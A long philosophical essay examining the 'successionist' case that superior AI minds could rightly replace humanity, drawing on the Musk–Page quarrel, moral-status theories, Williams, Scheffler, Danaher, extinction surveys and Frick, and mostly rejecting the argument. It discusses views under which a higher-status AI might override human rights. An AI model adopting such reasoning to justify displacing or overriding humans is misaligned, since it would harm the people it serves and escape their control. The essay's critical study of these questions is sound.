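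The quarrel was at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*, which draws on a New York Times report. Page described a future in which humans would merge with machines and different kinds of intelligence would compete. Musk thought the machines would destroy humanity. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument to 2013. In his account, as DP Tribune retells it, Page asked why it would matter if machines became more intelligent than humans, and Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should put out.

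The physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, describes the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a summary of his account, in which Page argued passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Tegmark adds that Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. In this account, Page called Musk a speciesist for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were silicon-based rather than carbon-based.

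Musk gave a harsher version in court in April 2026. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk wanted more than $150 billion in damages and told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. The story helped his case, so he had a reason to make Page sound reckless. Tegmark describes Page as expecting things to go well, while Musk describes him as willing to accept human extinction. Page may have held either view, or each at different times.

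### Equal status or higher status

In Tegmark's account, Page accuses Musk of treating equals unequally. If a digital mind can suffer as much as a person, ignoring its suffering because it runs on silicon is much like ignoring a person's suffering because of their skin colour.

The idea that the best minds should win suggests a second accusation, that humans refuse to admit that a superior mind has a greater claim than they do. Someone could easily accept the first and reject the second. People who campaign against racism want equal treatment for everyone, and they don't ask any race to die out so that a better one can have its land. If digital minds have the same moral status as humans, killing a human for the sake of a digital mind is as wrong as the reverse.

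Equal moral status for AIs and humans doesn't by itself support replacing humans. A successionist who starts from equal status must add that the AI successors would be much more numerous or would gain much more from our resources. Otherwise the successionist needs the stronger claim that a superior mind has higher moral status, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about prejudice because it also ranks minds, by ability instead of species.

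### What gives a mind moral status

On one account of moral status, a being matters if it is conscious, and especially if it can feel pleasure and pain. Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", holds that similar interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. On his view, a toothache is as bad in a dog as in a professor if it hurts as much and has no further effects.

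A second account, which goes back to Kant, bases the status of persons on rational agency. Persons can act for reasons and hold each other accountable for what they do. On this account a dog may still matter, but it lacks the status that makes it wrong to kill a person for the benefit of others.

On a graded account, a being's moral status rises with its mental capacities. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan defends this view in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) and summarises it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. The features that make a being matter come in degrees, so he thinks we should expect beings with more of them to matter more, unless something prevents it. On his view, people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish.

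None of these accounts bases moral status on how much a being knows. If a surgeon lost all her medical knowledge, she could no longer do her job, but killing her would be just as wrong as before. The closest criterion to knowledge in any of the accounts is the capacity for reasoning or understanding, which a mind can have while knowing very little. An advocate of the replacement argument therefore needs a further argument to get from premise 2, about how much AI can know, to a claim about AI's moral status.

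The same machine can also have moral status on one account and lack it on another. If status requires consciousness, the machine's status depends on the unresolved dispute between biologicists and functionalists that Schwitzgebel and Pober describe. If status requires only rational agency, a machine that feels nothing might qualify, provided it really acts for reasons and can answer for what it does. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that an AI could have welfare without being conscious, and that there is a significant probability that some AI systems have welfare now or will soon.

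In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that we should give a being some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it matters. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in August 2025, when it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, while saying it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. This is an easy precaution against wronging a being that may matter, but it doesn't support the idea that the being may matter more than we do.

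### Could anyone rank above a person?

In a 2009 paper on human enhancement, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement is unlikely to give anyone a higher moral status than that of a person. He thinks of personhood as a threshold, so anyone with the capacity for practical reasoning and mutual accountability has the full status of a person, and having more of that capacity makes no difference. Similarly, citizens get one vote when they turn 18 and don't gain more as they get older. Enhancement would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status".

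In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies with Thomas Douglas's distinction between two sorts of threshold. Once a being passes a strong threshold, no further improvement changes its status. Past a weak threshold, a very large improvement might change it, but moderate ones don't. Agar's example is a Spanish school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. The school treats all intermediate students alike, although they vary a good deal, but a student who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all human adults might be in the same moral class and a superintelligent being in the next one.

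Buchanan also asks why, if this higher status exists, we find it so hard to describe. Agar answers that we should expect this difficulty. If the status depends on a way of reasoning we don't have, we can't fully understand it, because anyone who did would already be able to reason that way. This argument applies Walker's worry about truths beyond our reach to morality.

Agar's positive argument is an induction from three cases: rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can presumably improve without limit, he thinks it unlikely that our moral status is the highest possible. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial life, which also extrapolates from very little, and points out that astronomers have only one case.

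Each step Agar describes, from rocks to sheep to persons, adds a new kind of capacity. Sheep can feel, and persons can also consider reasons and hold each other responsible. A mind that reasons a million times better than we do may only have more of what persons already have. To support a moral status above that of persons, Agar needs another new kind of capacity, and induction from three cases is a weak reason to expect one.

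Jeff McMahan (2009) tries to say what it might be in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. He suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvement, but thinks that combinations of improved abilities could produce new ones. For example, "supra-persons" might be able to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This would make them better moral agents than anyone who relies on empathy. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that moral status stops exactly at our level "too congenial to be true".

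McMahan's example is awkward for successionists, although it does involve a kind of knowledge. A supra-person who killed a frightened human would feel the human's fear, and would have the kind of knowledge that Mary lacked in her black-and-white room. A successor that surpassed us only in mathematics and physics wouldn't have the capacity McMahan describes.

### Killing one human to save one superior mind

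Suppose a superior mind will be destroyed unless someone kills a healthy human. Neither has done anything wrong, and nobody else is affected. The theories give different answers.

| View | May someone kill the human? |
|---|---|
| Singer's equal weight for similar interests, with a duty to produce the best outcome | Yes, if the superior mind would lose more by dying |
| Buchanan's threshold | No, since both are persons with the same status |
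| McMahan's supra-persons | No, since his examples require hundreds of them |
| Agar's post-persons | Possibly, if the gap in status is large enough |
| Douglas on post-persons | Possibly, since he accepts that humans could become easier to sacrifice, but he gives no ratio |
| Kagan's graded view | Possibly, if the gap is like the one between fish and humans |

The first answer doesn't follow from equal status alone. Kagan points out that someone can give humans and animals the same status and still hold that both have a right not to be killed for others' benefit. The permission to kill comes from the duty to produce the best outcome.

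McMahan's numbers show how far a higher status could be from justifying a one-for-one exchange. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person only to stop about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. If the others were supra-persons, he thinks 950 or 900 might be enough. At 900, each supra-person counts for

1,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 1.11 ordinary people.

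A single supra-person would have to count for 1,000 to make killing one human permissible. If the same ratio held for larger numbers, killing all eight billion humans would require 8 billion × 900 = 7.2 trillion supra-persons whose lives depended on it. Their ability to learn more physics if we were gone would not be enough.

Kagan's view could be less protective of humans. He lets a being's status affect both how much its welfare counts and the strength of its right against harm. It can be permissible to kill a fish to save a human, partly because a fish's right is weaker than a person's. If a superior being were as far above us as we are above fish, the same reasoning could apply to us. Kagan finds the possibility of superior beings humbling but not unacceptable. He doesn't say how large a gap to expect, and a successionist would have to show that the gap was enormous.

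Agar thinks the danger is greatest when the superior beings want something from us. He contrasts "supreme emergencies", in which killing a few people is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, with "supreme opportunities", in which killing them would bring a great benefit. Among ordinary persons, an emergency can sometimes justify killing but an opportunity can't. We might sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town, but we don't let medical researchers kill volunteers, however much they would learn. But we do let them kill monkeys to learn about Parkinson's disease. Agar fears that post-persons could be entitled to use us in the same way, and concludes that we shouldn't create them.

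Agar accepts nearly everything an advocate of replacement could want about the moral status of superior minds, yet still opposes building them. In Agar's view, their needs would take precedence over ours once they existed. But beings that don't exist have no needs, and Agar thinks we have no duty to bring them into existence.

Douglas disagrees in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012). He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no persons, and an observer who can add persons. Adding them would make life worse for the animals, partly because persons could permissibly use them, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think it would clearly be wrong to add the persons. By the same reasoning, the value of post-persons' lives might justify creating them even if ordinary people ended up worse off.

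Douglas's observer isn't one of the animals, though, and it would be strange to tell a rhesus monkey that it had a duty to help create the species that would experiment on it. His argument also appeals to how good post-persons' lives would be for the post-persons themselves, which makes it closer to Shiller's argument than to the argument from knowledge.

Higher status might also give superior minds power over us without giving them a right to kill us. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that adults run democracies too complicated for children to take part in, and that most people think adults have a right to do so. Beings that could cooperate in far more sophisticated ways than we can might have a similar right to set up institutions that no human could understand. This would be a serious loss for us, but we could survive it, as children survive being unable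 to vote.

### The physicist and the child

If knowing more gave a being higher moral status, more knowledgeable humans would have higher status than other humans. Suppose a physicist has 1,000 points of knowledge and a six-year-old has 10. If status were proportional to knowledge, the physicist's headache would matter a hundred times as much as an equally painful headache in the child. The physicist would gain status with every discovery and lose it as dementia set in. A person with a severe cognitive disability might rank below the child for life. Hardly anyone who says that a more knowledgeable AI should outrank humanity would use this principle to decide which patients to treat first.

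Someone who thinks moral status comes in degrees can improve the view by basing status on capacities instead of knowledge. A child may one day understand more than a physicist does, and Kagan thinks a being's status depends partly on what it could become. He thinks it also depends partly on what the being could have been, which raises the status of people whose disabilities prevented them from developing ordinary capacities. But some adults are still better at reasoning than others, so small differences in status remain between them.

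Kagan's best reply is that moral rules have to suit the people who use them. We are bad at measuring each other's minds, so we would constantly misapply rules with many levels of status. Rules that work for beings like us would probably have about half a dozen levels, with one for all normal adults and a few more for different groups of animals. A physicist and a bus driver would then have the same status. The rules would allow exceptions only in unmistakable cases. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and begins to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer. It should have the same status as we do, although it is still a dog.

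This also answers Page's accusation of unequal treatment, since an AI with the relevant capacities would qualify in the same way as the retriever. But the reply depends on the limits of the people applying the rules, and Kagan accepts that better judges might use more levels. A superintelligent AI could probably measure everyone's capacities easily, and with such a judge the bus driver might lose the protection that our poor judgement provides.

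Kagan could say that humans and AIs living together would need rules that both could follow, so the rules could draw only the distinctions that the weaker judges could make. That may be right, but it is an odd reason for treating people as equals. Few of us think that a bus driver is worth slightly less than other people and that we ignore the difference because it is too hard to measure.

People with very severe cognitive disabilities are a harder case for everyone who bases status on mental capacities. Kagan accepts that some of them might have a lower status than other people, although he suggests the best rules might make this true only in the most extreme cases. Buchanan's threshold doesn't obviously protect them either, since some can't hold others accountable. McMahan observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a person. Nobody would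 suggest doing this to a human being, even one with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee. He thinks no one has justified both judgements.

If we are more confident that we should protect these people than we are in any theory of mental capacities, we have reason to doubt that capacities are all that matters. One alternative is that being human matters in itself, a view Page and Singer call a prejudice.

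### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this alternative in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. Like Samuel, Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which to judge whether humans are important. He thinks our preference for humans requires nothing more than their importance to us, though its critics often assume that its defenders must believe humans are important to the universe.

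Racists rarely think "he's white" is enough of a reason. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character, and their case fails when these are refuted. Williams thinks "she's a human being", by contrast, can be a complete reason. A passer-by can give it for pulling a stranger out of a river, without finding out how clever the stranger is. This would explain why we protect people with severe disabilities without checking whether they pass a test.

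Williams also gave the argument as a lecture at Princeton, and The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports another difference he saw between speciesism and racism. Members of oppressed races have spoken up for their own rights, but nobody expects animals to do so, and the only question is how we will treat them. This part of his defence doesn't carry over to AI, because a digital mind could argue for its rights in better prose than most of us can write. That is true even though such a speech would be weak evidence that it had feelings, since companies train AI on human writing.

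*A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, lists several objections from the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that species membership is arbitrary, and that speciesism is more like racism than Williams admits. Another is that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, on which people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that theory, a racist who cared nothing for other races might have no reason to treat them well.

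Williams sums up his position with the question "Which side are you on?" Singer objects that people have asked the same question in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, often to silence anyone who thought the other side had a point. If loyalty to one's own group were enough to justify an action, it would excuse far too much.

Williams's claim about the cosmic point of view is also less useful against critics of speciesism than it looks. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of course notes on his essay, points out that these critics don't need a cosmic point of view either. They can judge from a human point of view, as Williams does, and conclude, unlike him, that animals matter as much as we do.

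These objections seem to show that being human can't be the only thing that matters. If the retriever wrote poetry, it would be cruel to ignore its pain because of its species. But Williams may still be right that people can have special reasons to care for each other. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends his side against those who think species membership is morally irrelevant.

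Loyalty within a family suggests a reasonable limit on loyalty to humanity. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before he rescues two strangers, and we wouldn't assume he thinks she is worth more than both of them, but he may not kill a stranger to get her a new kidney. Loyalty to humanity could similarly let us keep our share of the world when a superior mind wanted it, without allowing us to torture digital minds for fun. But it would also let the superior minds prefer each other, so it can't by itself explain why they would be wrong to kill us.

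### Wiser invaders

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a scenario that is a good test of all these views. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet approaching Earth and translate messages showing that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take our resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. We might be able to stop them with a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander asks whether we should try, and bets that even Page would fight for the humans.

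Alexander doesn't think this would make Page a speciesist. Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out were not being racist, because they objected to being killed and would have objected whatever the colonists looked like. He concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property take priority over questions about who is more advanced.

Rights of this kind limit which trade-offs anyone may make. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. The five lives are worth more in total, but nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. The surgeon has no right to trade away the visitor's life, so comparing the worth of the lives is irrelevant, even if the five are brilliant physicists and the visitor never finished school.

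We already apply this to the pursuit of knowledge. As Agar notes, strict rules protect the subjects of medical experiments even when breaking the rules might bring great benefits. If researchers may not kill one unwilling person to learn how to cure a disease, it would be very surprising if the aliens were allowed to kill eight billion to learn more about the universe.

Alexander also says that if the aliens want to kill us, they aren't as superior as they think. This is true if superiority includes moral wisdom, but it assumes that killing us would be wrong, which is the point in dispute. The aliens might reply that they understand morality better than we do and have found that we lack the rights we claim. Agar's view gives this reply some force, because he thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals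 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

But anyone can check the mathematicians' claim. If x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9x = 9, so x = 1. The mathematicians also gain nothing if Agar believes them. The aliens would be asking us to accept a conclusion that we couldn't check and that would give them our planet. Many colonists also sincerely but wrongly believed that they were superior.

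Rights may have exceptions. McMahan argues that almost nobody really thinks they are absolute, since most people would allow the killing of one innocent person to prevent a large enough massacre. If the aliens' sun had exploded and trillions of them would die without the Earth, their case would be much stronger. But it would rest on saving lives, and would be just as strong if they knew less than we do.

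The other argument for overriding our rights is that an AI could have higher moral status than we do. Agar thinks persons may be protected from sacrifice only because nothing has higher status, in which case the arrival of beings with higher status would end that protection. His evidence is that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys. But our treatment of animals is a poor guide to what status permits. Even Kagan, who believes that animals have lower status than people, calls that treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Douglas makes a similar point. Agar assumes that post-persons, the beings with higher status, would always treat us as morality requires. Douglas replies that we don't treat monkeys as morality requires, so our experiments on them tell us little about how such beings would treat us.

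Even if the aliens had a right to kill us, it wouldn't follow that we should let them. The workers at Agar's nuclear plant may be the right people to sacrifice if the town has no other hope, but it is far from obvious that they would be wrong to run. The replacement argument concludes that humanity should give way, which requires both that the successor is permitted to replace us and that we have a duty to let it.

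So rights seem to settle the case of the fleet without our having to decide whether the aliens are worth more than we are. But suppose the fleet stays in orbit and offers every human a long and comfortable life in return for having no children, and everyone freely accepts. Like any peaceful extinction, this one would have no victims, so an appeal to rights gives no reason to refuse the offer. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't come by force.

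## Scheffler's infertile world and what knowledge needs from a future

People who freely accepted the aliens' offer of a comfortable life without children might still find that much of what they did no longer seemed worth doing once they knew that nobody would come after them. The New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler explored this possibility in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which he later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "the afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death.

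In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you know that you will live a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent just because the asteroid wouldn't shorten their own life, and he concludes that we care about things we will never experience. He also thinks few people would respond by weighing the end of all torture and oppression against the end of all love and friendship. Most of us would be dismayed, because we want the people and things we value to last.

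The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving children and friends, which is horrible enough to hide any other reason for dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early as a result. Everyone now alive will die before long in our world too, and the only difference is that no new people will replace those in the novel. Most of the characters become apathetic, and even sex loses its appeal. Theo Faron, an Oxford don, keeps trying to enjoy books, music and wine but rarely does.

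Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. The conjecture doesn't depend on every detail of the novel. If it is right, we are less selfish than we think. We don't treat the eventual death of everyone now alive as an emergency, but we would think it a catastrophe if future strangers were never born.

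Scheffler answers the objection that people in the novel are worried about themselves, since the youngest will have nobody to look after them in old age. He imagines robots that look after them well, and he does not believe people would then face the end of humanity calmly. He also asks whether they are upset only because they had expected humanity to last. He thinks a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would lack confidence from the start, but this is a guess, and people raised in such a world might adapt better than he expects.

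### The cancer researcher and the physicist

Scheffler's main example is a scientist looking for a cure for cancer. A cure may be many decades away, so in an infertile world she and her younger colleagues might run out of time. A cure is also meant to spare large numbers of people from the disease over a long period. If the last baby is born this year and scientists find the cure in sixty years, every patient will be about sixty or older, and within another sixty years almost nobody will be left to treat.

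It isn't surprising that a scientist would give up a goal she can't reach. Scheffler finds it more revealing that she keeps working in the ordinary world, even though she may expect to die before anyone finds the cure. She is willing to work for a result she will never see, as long as somebody benefits from it.

A theoretical physicist who wants to know why the universe is expanding, by contrast, could reach her goal next year, with or without future generations. If knowledge is good in itself (premise 1), her discovery should apparently be just as good in an infertile world.

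Scheffler is less sure, because he suspects that our idea of a good life, which includes learning, assumes that each life has its place in a long chain of generations. Without that chain, trying to understand quantum mechanics might not be as rewarding as it is now. He imagines a historian who loses faith in his research on Bulgarian military history when he learns that humanity is about to end. Scheffler sees some appeal both in saying that the historian is making a mistake and in saying that he has discovered that the value of his work had always depended on its place in an ongoing human history.

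Someone can want an answer without being willing to spend a career finding it. Suppose an astronomer in the infertile world has waited twenty years for a telescope to show whether a distant planet has life. She would surely still want to look when the data arrive, but she might well refuse to spend another twenty years building the next telescope. Scientists give up a lot for their work, and one thing that makes this reasonable is that many other people, most of them not yet born, will use the results. An answer that a few ageing people can enjoy for a few years is worth having, but it may not justify two decades of work.

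If this is right, knowledge gets some of its value from the survival of a community that can use it, teach it and build on it. Part of its value, like that of Lincoln's pen, would then depend on its relation to other things. A successionist could accept this and still say that a machine's discovery is worth as much as a person's, provided the machine belongs to a community with a future. But ending humanity would take away some of the value of the last human researchers' work, unless the successor counted as part of their community.

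### Must the community be human?

Scheffler asks in a footnote whether the people who come after us must be human. Suppose humans were about to disappear, but a new species of persons was about to emerge on Earth. If this restored our confidence in our work, then we need there to be people of some kind, not humans in particular. Or we may need people who share our values and keep up our traditions. In that case, even human descendants would not help if they cared about nothing we care about.

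Scheffler thinks the new species might give us "some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good to us as our own survival. We like to think of the future as a party we had to leave early, where we would still know some of the guests and fit in with the rest. He doubts we could feel this way about a world of nonhuman persons.

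John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is more optimistic. In the first of his argument's two steps, he accepts that our lives get some of their meaning from the lives that will follow ours, but he says those who follow need only be "human-like beings". He concludes that genes don't matter here, because the prospect of universal infertility would upset even people with no children or relatives to lose. In his view, future beings must think roughly as we do, share many of our values and be willing to preserve and build on our knowledge and art.

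In the second step, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could meet these conditions, perhaps better than biological children. They could be tireless researchers with better minds and fewer illnesses. Because they wouldn't need air or water, they could also travel to other stars and carry on human projects after the Earth became uninhabitable. He thinks we should judge by their behaviour whether they are conscious, as we do with each other.

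The first step is too quick. If we care whether strangers have children, family ties can't be all that matters, but strangers' children are still human. Similarly, someone who wants Welsh to survive needn't be related to the children who will speak it, but it doesn't follow that Spanish-speaking children would do just as well.

Danaher also changes the asteroid case so that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and a catastrophe will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks we would feel about as much despair as in the original case. Perhaps we would, but this shows only that we would mind losing artificial offspring once they were all we had. Similarly, a widow who has remarried would be devastated to lose her second husband, but that wouldn't mean that losing her first hadn't mattered.

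Danaher's point about durability partly answers an objection he reports from the philosopher Mark Johnston. Johnston says Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor with the next investor's money. If the value of each generation's work came entirely from the generation after it, the last generation's work would have no value. The work of the generation before it would then have no value either, and so on back to us.

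The collapse happens only if all the value comes from later generations. Suppose instead that each generation's work has a value of 1 on its own, plus half the value of the next generation's work. The last generation's work is then worth 1, the one before it 1.5, and the one before that 1.75. In general, a generation that lives k generations before the end has work worth

2 − (1/2)ᵏ,

which for k = 10 is already about 1.999. These numbers are invented, but they fit Scheffler's observation that we aren't troubled by the end of the universe in billions of years, though we would be by the end of humanity next century. He thinks we need humanity to last for a long time after us, but not forever. In Shiller's proposal, where humanity might take a thousand years to die out, only the last few generations would then lose much.

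Danaher says that we could have biological and artificial offspring at the same time, and he doesn't recommend replacing humanity. He adds that safety or inequality might be good enough reasons not to create the artificial ones. His argument concerns what would make our own lives more meaningful, not how much the offspring would know or enjoy. A successionist can use his claim that artificial beings could carry on what we started, but would need another argument for not having human children.

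### Three possible successors

Whether a successor could supply the continuation Danaher describes depends on what it would do with our questions. It might take them up where people left off. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, so machines are already helping to continue human inquiries. A mathematician in the last human generation could leave a half-finished proof and expect the successor to complete it, as she might now expect of a student, so she would have more reason to keep working than anyone in James's novel.

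Even with a successor, the cancer researcher's work would lose its point. The successor might complete her research in an afternoon, but the cure would save nobody once there were no human patients. The same is true of research into making homes safer in earthquakes. A successor can continue research that people pursue for its own sake, but people do a great deal of research for the sake of other people, and no successor could restore the point of that research after we were gone.

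A much more capable successor might find our questions trivial. Danaher sees this danger and says in a footnote that artificial offspring must not be "drastically different from us". Their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, so that they keep caring about our projects. This condition rules out the successors in the replacement argument, such as Walker's superhuman philosophers and de Garis's artilects. An advocate can't easily combine Danaher's argument with premise 2, because the further a successor's knowledge goes beyond ours, the less reason we have to expect it to continue our projects.

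The advocate might answer that scientists expect later work to overtake their own and don't despair about it. Kepler would probably have been delighted to learn that Newton had explained his laws of planetary motion, but Newton built on those laws. A successor that could work out all of human mathematics from scratch in a week would have no use for ours, and the last human mathematicians would know that nothing they proved made any difference to what came later.

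A successor that already knew everything would have no inquiries left to continue. If inquiry is only a way of getting answers, this could count as success, just as cancer researchers would celebrate a cure that put them all out of work. But people also value inquiry as an activity, much as they value playing music, and they would not want music to stop because someone had written the best possible symphony.

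People who lived beside an all-knowing machine could still work things out for themselves. Scheffler's remarks about games suggest what this might be like. A game creates a small artificial world in which something unimportant, such as putting a hotel on a square in Monopoly, matters for a while. Proving a theorem whose proof the machine could supply on request would be a little like doing a crossword with the solution on the next page. Many people enjoy crosswords, but Scheffler suspects games are enjoyable partly because they offer relief from things that really matter, and he isn't sure people would still want to play if little else mattered.

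If the machine replaced us, nobody would be learning anything, so its knowledge could not gain value from later discoveries. It would have to be valuable simply because the machine had it, and Moore thought that knowledge by itself had little or no value. So although this successor seems best on the simplest reading of premise 3, because it knows the most, Scheffler's account gives its knowledge the least support.

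### What people think about extinction

Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, so psychologists can test at least some of it. The closest experiments are in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 per cent or the one from 80 to 100 per cent. Those who chose the second step found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning that they thought the end of humanity added more badness than the deaths of four-fifths of all people.

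The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
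| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The version about sterility is close to Scheffler's infertile world. Twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the version about killing, which suggests that thinking about the deaths had drawn attention away from the loss of the future. The difference among American participants was in the same direction, but small enough that it could be due to chance. No majority in either country thought the step to complete sterility was the worse one.

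This counts against the claim that everyone finds it obvious that extinction is far worse than a recoverable disaster. It counts less against Scheffler, because nobody asked the participants about their own activities. Someone could think that the sterility of billions of people was already dreadful and also that she would see no reason to finish her book in a childless world.

The description of a wonderful future had the largest effect. Oxford students responded to it in much the same way, with the share rising from 37 to 77 per cent. But participants read both that humanity would have a future without war, crime or depression if it survived, and that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever if it didn't. The experiment therefore can't show how much the loss of knowledge alone mattered to them.

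*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which about two-thirds of American participants and 70 per cent of Chinese participants said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Between 6.5 and 9.1 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. One of the most strongly endorsed reasons it would be bad was that all human progress would be lost. A successor that preserved our science and art would weaken this reason, but the researchers didn't ask about one.

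Pollsters have mostly asked what people expect or fear from AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 45 per cent were not. Neither result measures opposition to replacement. Faggella could expect terrible harm from a badly built AI and still hope for a worthy successor. Someone who isn't worried may think that extinction is unlikely. De Garis's votes come closer to measuring opposition, but they also mix values with forecasts.

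People's answers to a direct question about replacement would also depend on the kind of successor they imagined. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Lucius Caviola says that only about 23 per cent of ordinary people think AI could be conscious even in principle. Experts he surveyed with Brad Saad gave a 90 per cent probability that it could. Many people who rejected an AI successor might therefore be picturing a world in which nobody felt anything.

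A better survey could adapt Parfit's question again by asking participants to compare a future in which humanity continues, one in which humans die out peacefully and conscious machines carry on their science and art, and one with nobody. If most people thought the step from humans to machines was worse than the step from machines to nobody, this would support Scheffler's doubt that nonhuman persons could take our place. The opposite answer would support Danaher.

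### Why attitudes don't settle the matter

Even if everyone in an infertile world lost interest in research, research there could still have value. Scheffler separates the claim that things would matter less to us without a future from the claim that they would be less valuable. Surveys and experiments can directly support only the first claim.

He does think we tacitly accept both. Suppose someone in the infertile world could take a drug that made her believe, falsely, that humanity would continue. She would enthusiastically go back to her cancer research, but before taking the drug she wouldn't expect it to make the research worthwhile again. So she must think the value of the research depends on whether humanity has a future, not on whether she believes it does. But Scheffler allows that people could be mistaken about this, at least for intellectual work.

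In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018), the philosopher Travis Timmerman asks how people ought to react to the news that nobody will live on after them, rather than how they would. The two can easily differ. A depressed astronomer may see no point in looking at the stars, but her illness doesn't make astronomy worthless. If everyone on Earth became depressed for the same reason, we would still have to ask whether it was a good reason.

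The cancer researcher has a good reason, because her cure would help few people or none. The physicist would find it harder to say what she had lost, since the answer she is looking for would still be true and she could still understand it. She could say that nobody would build on her discovery, which does seem a loss, but it would hardly make the discovery worthless.

People's attitudes could also mislead us in the other direction. If companies sold charming artificial children for a century, the last humans might feel cheerful about being the last. Scheffler's prediction about how they would feel would then be wrong, but they could still be mistaken about what the world was losing, especially if the artificial children felt nothing.

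## Frick and Cohen on keeping humanity for its own sake

The philosopher Johann Frick gives one account of what the world would lose if humanity died out. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will want humanity to survive. Fanciullo rejects this argument in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), but explains that Frick is comparing humanity to the wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures, which we also want to last.

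This gives us a reason to preserve humanity without giving us a reason to add happy people. Someone who values the Grand Canyon has reason to protect it, but no reason to dig a second one. Similarly, a person can want humanity to survive without thinking that 20 billion people would be better than 10 billion. A successionist therefore can't answer Frick by pointing to a trillion happy digital minds.

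Frick bases humanity's value on the ability of human beings to use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and enjoy art and music, gain scientific knowledge and have a sense of their own history. Gaining knowledge is only one of these abilities, so a successor that did nothing except discover things would have only part of what makes humanity valuable.

Frick thinks we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". On his view, this reason could lapse if future lives were not worth living.

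### Would a successor inherit humanity's value?

If humanity is valuable because of the capacities on Frick's list, it would be arbitrary to deny the same kind of value to conscious machines that had all of them. A successionist might conclude that the world would lose nothing if such machines replaced us.

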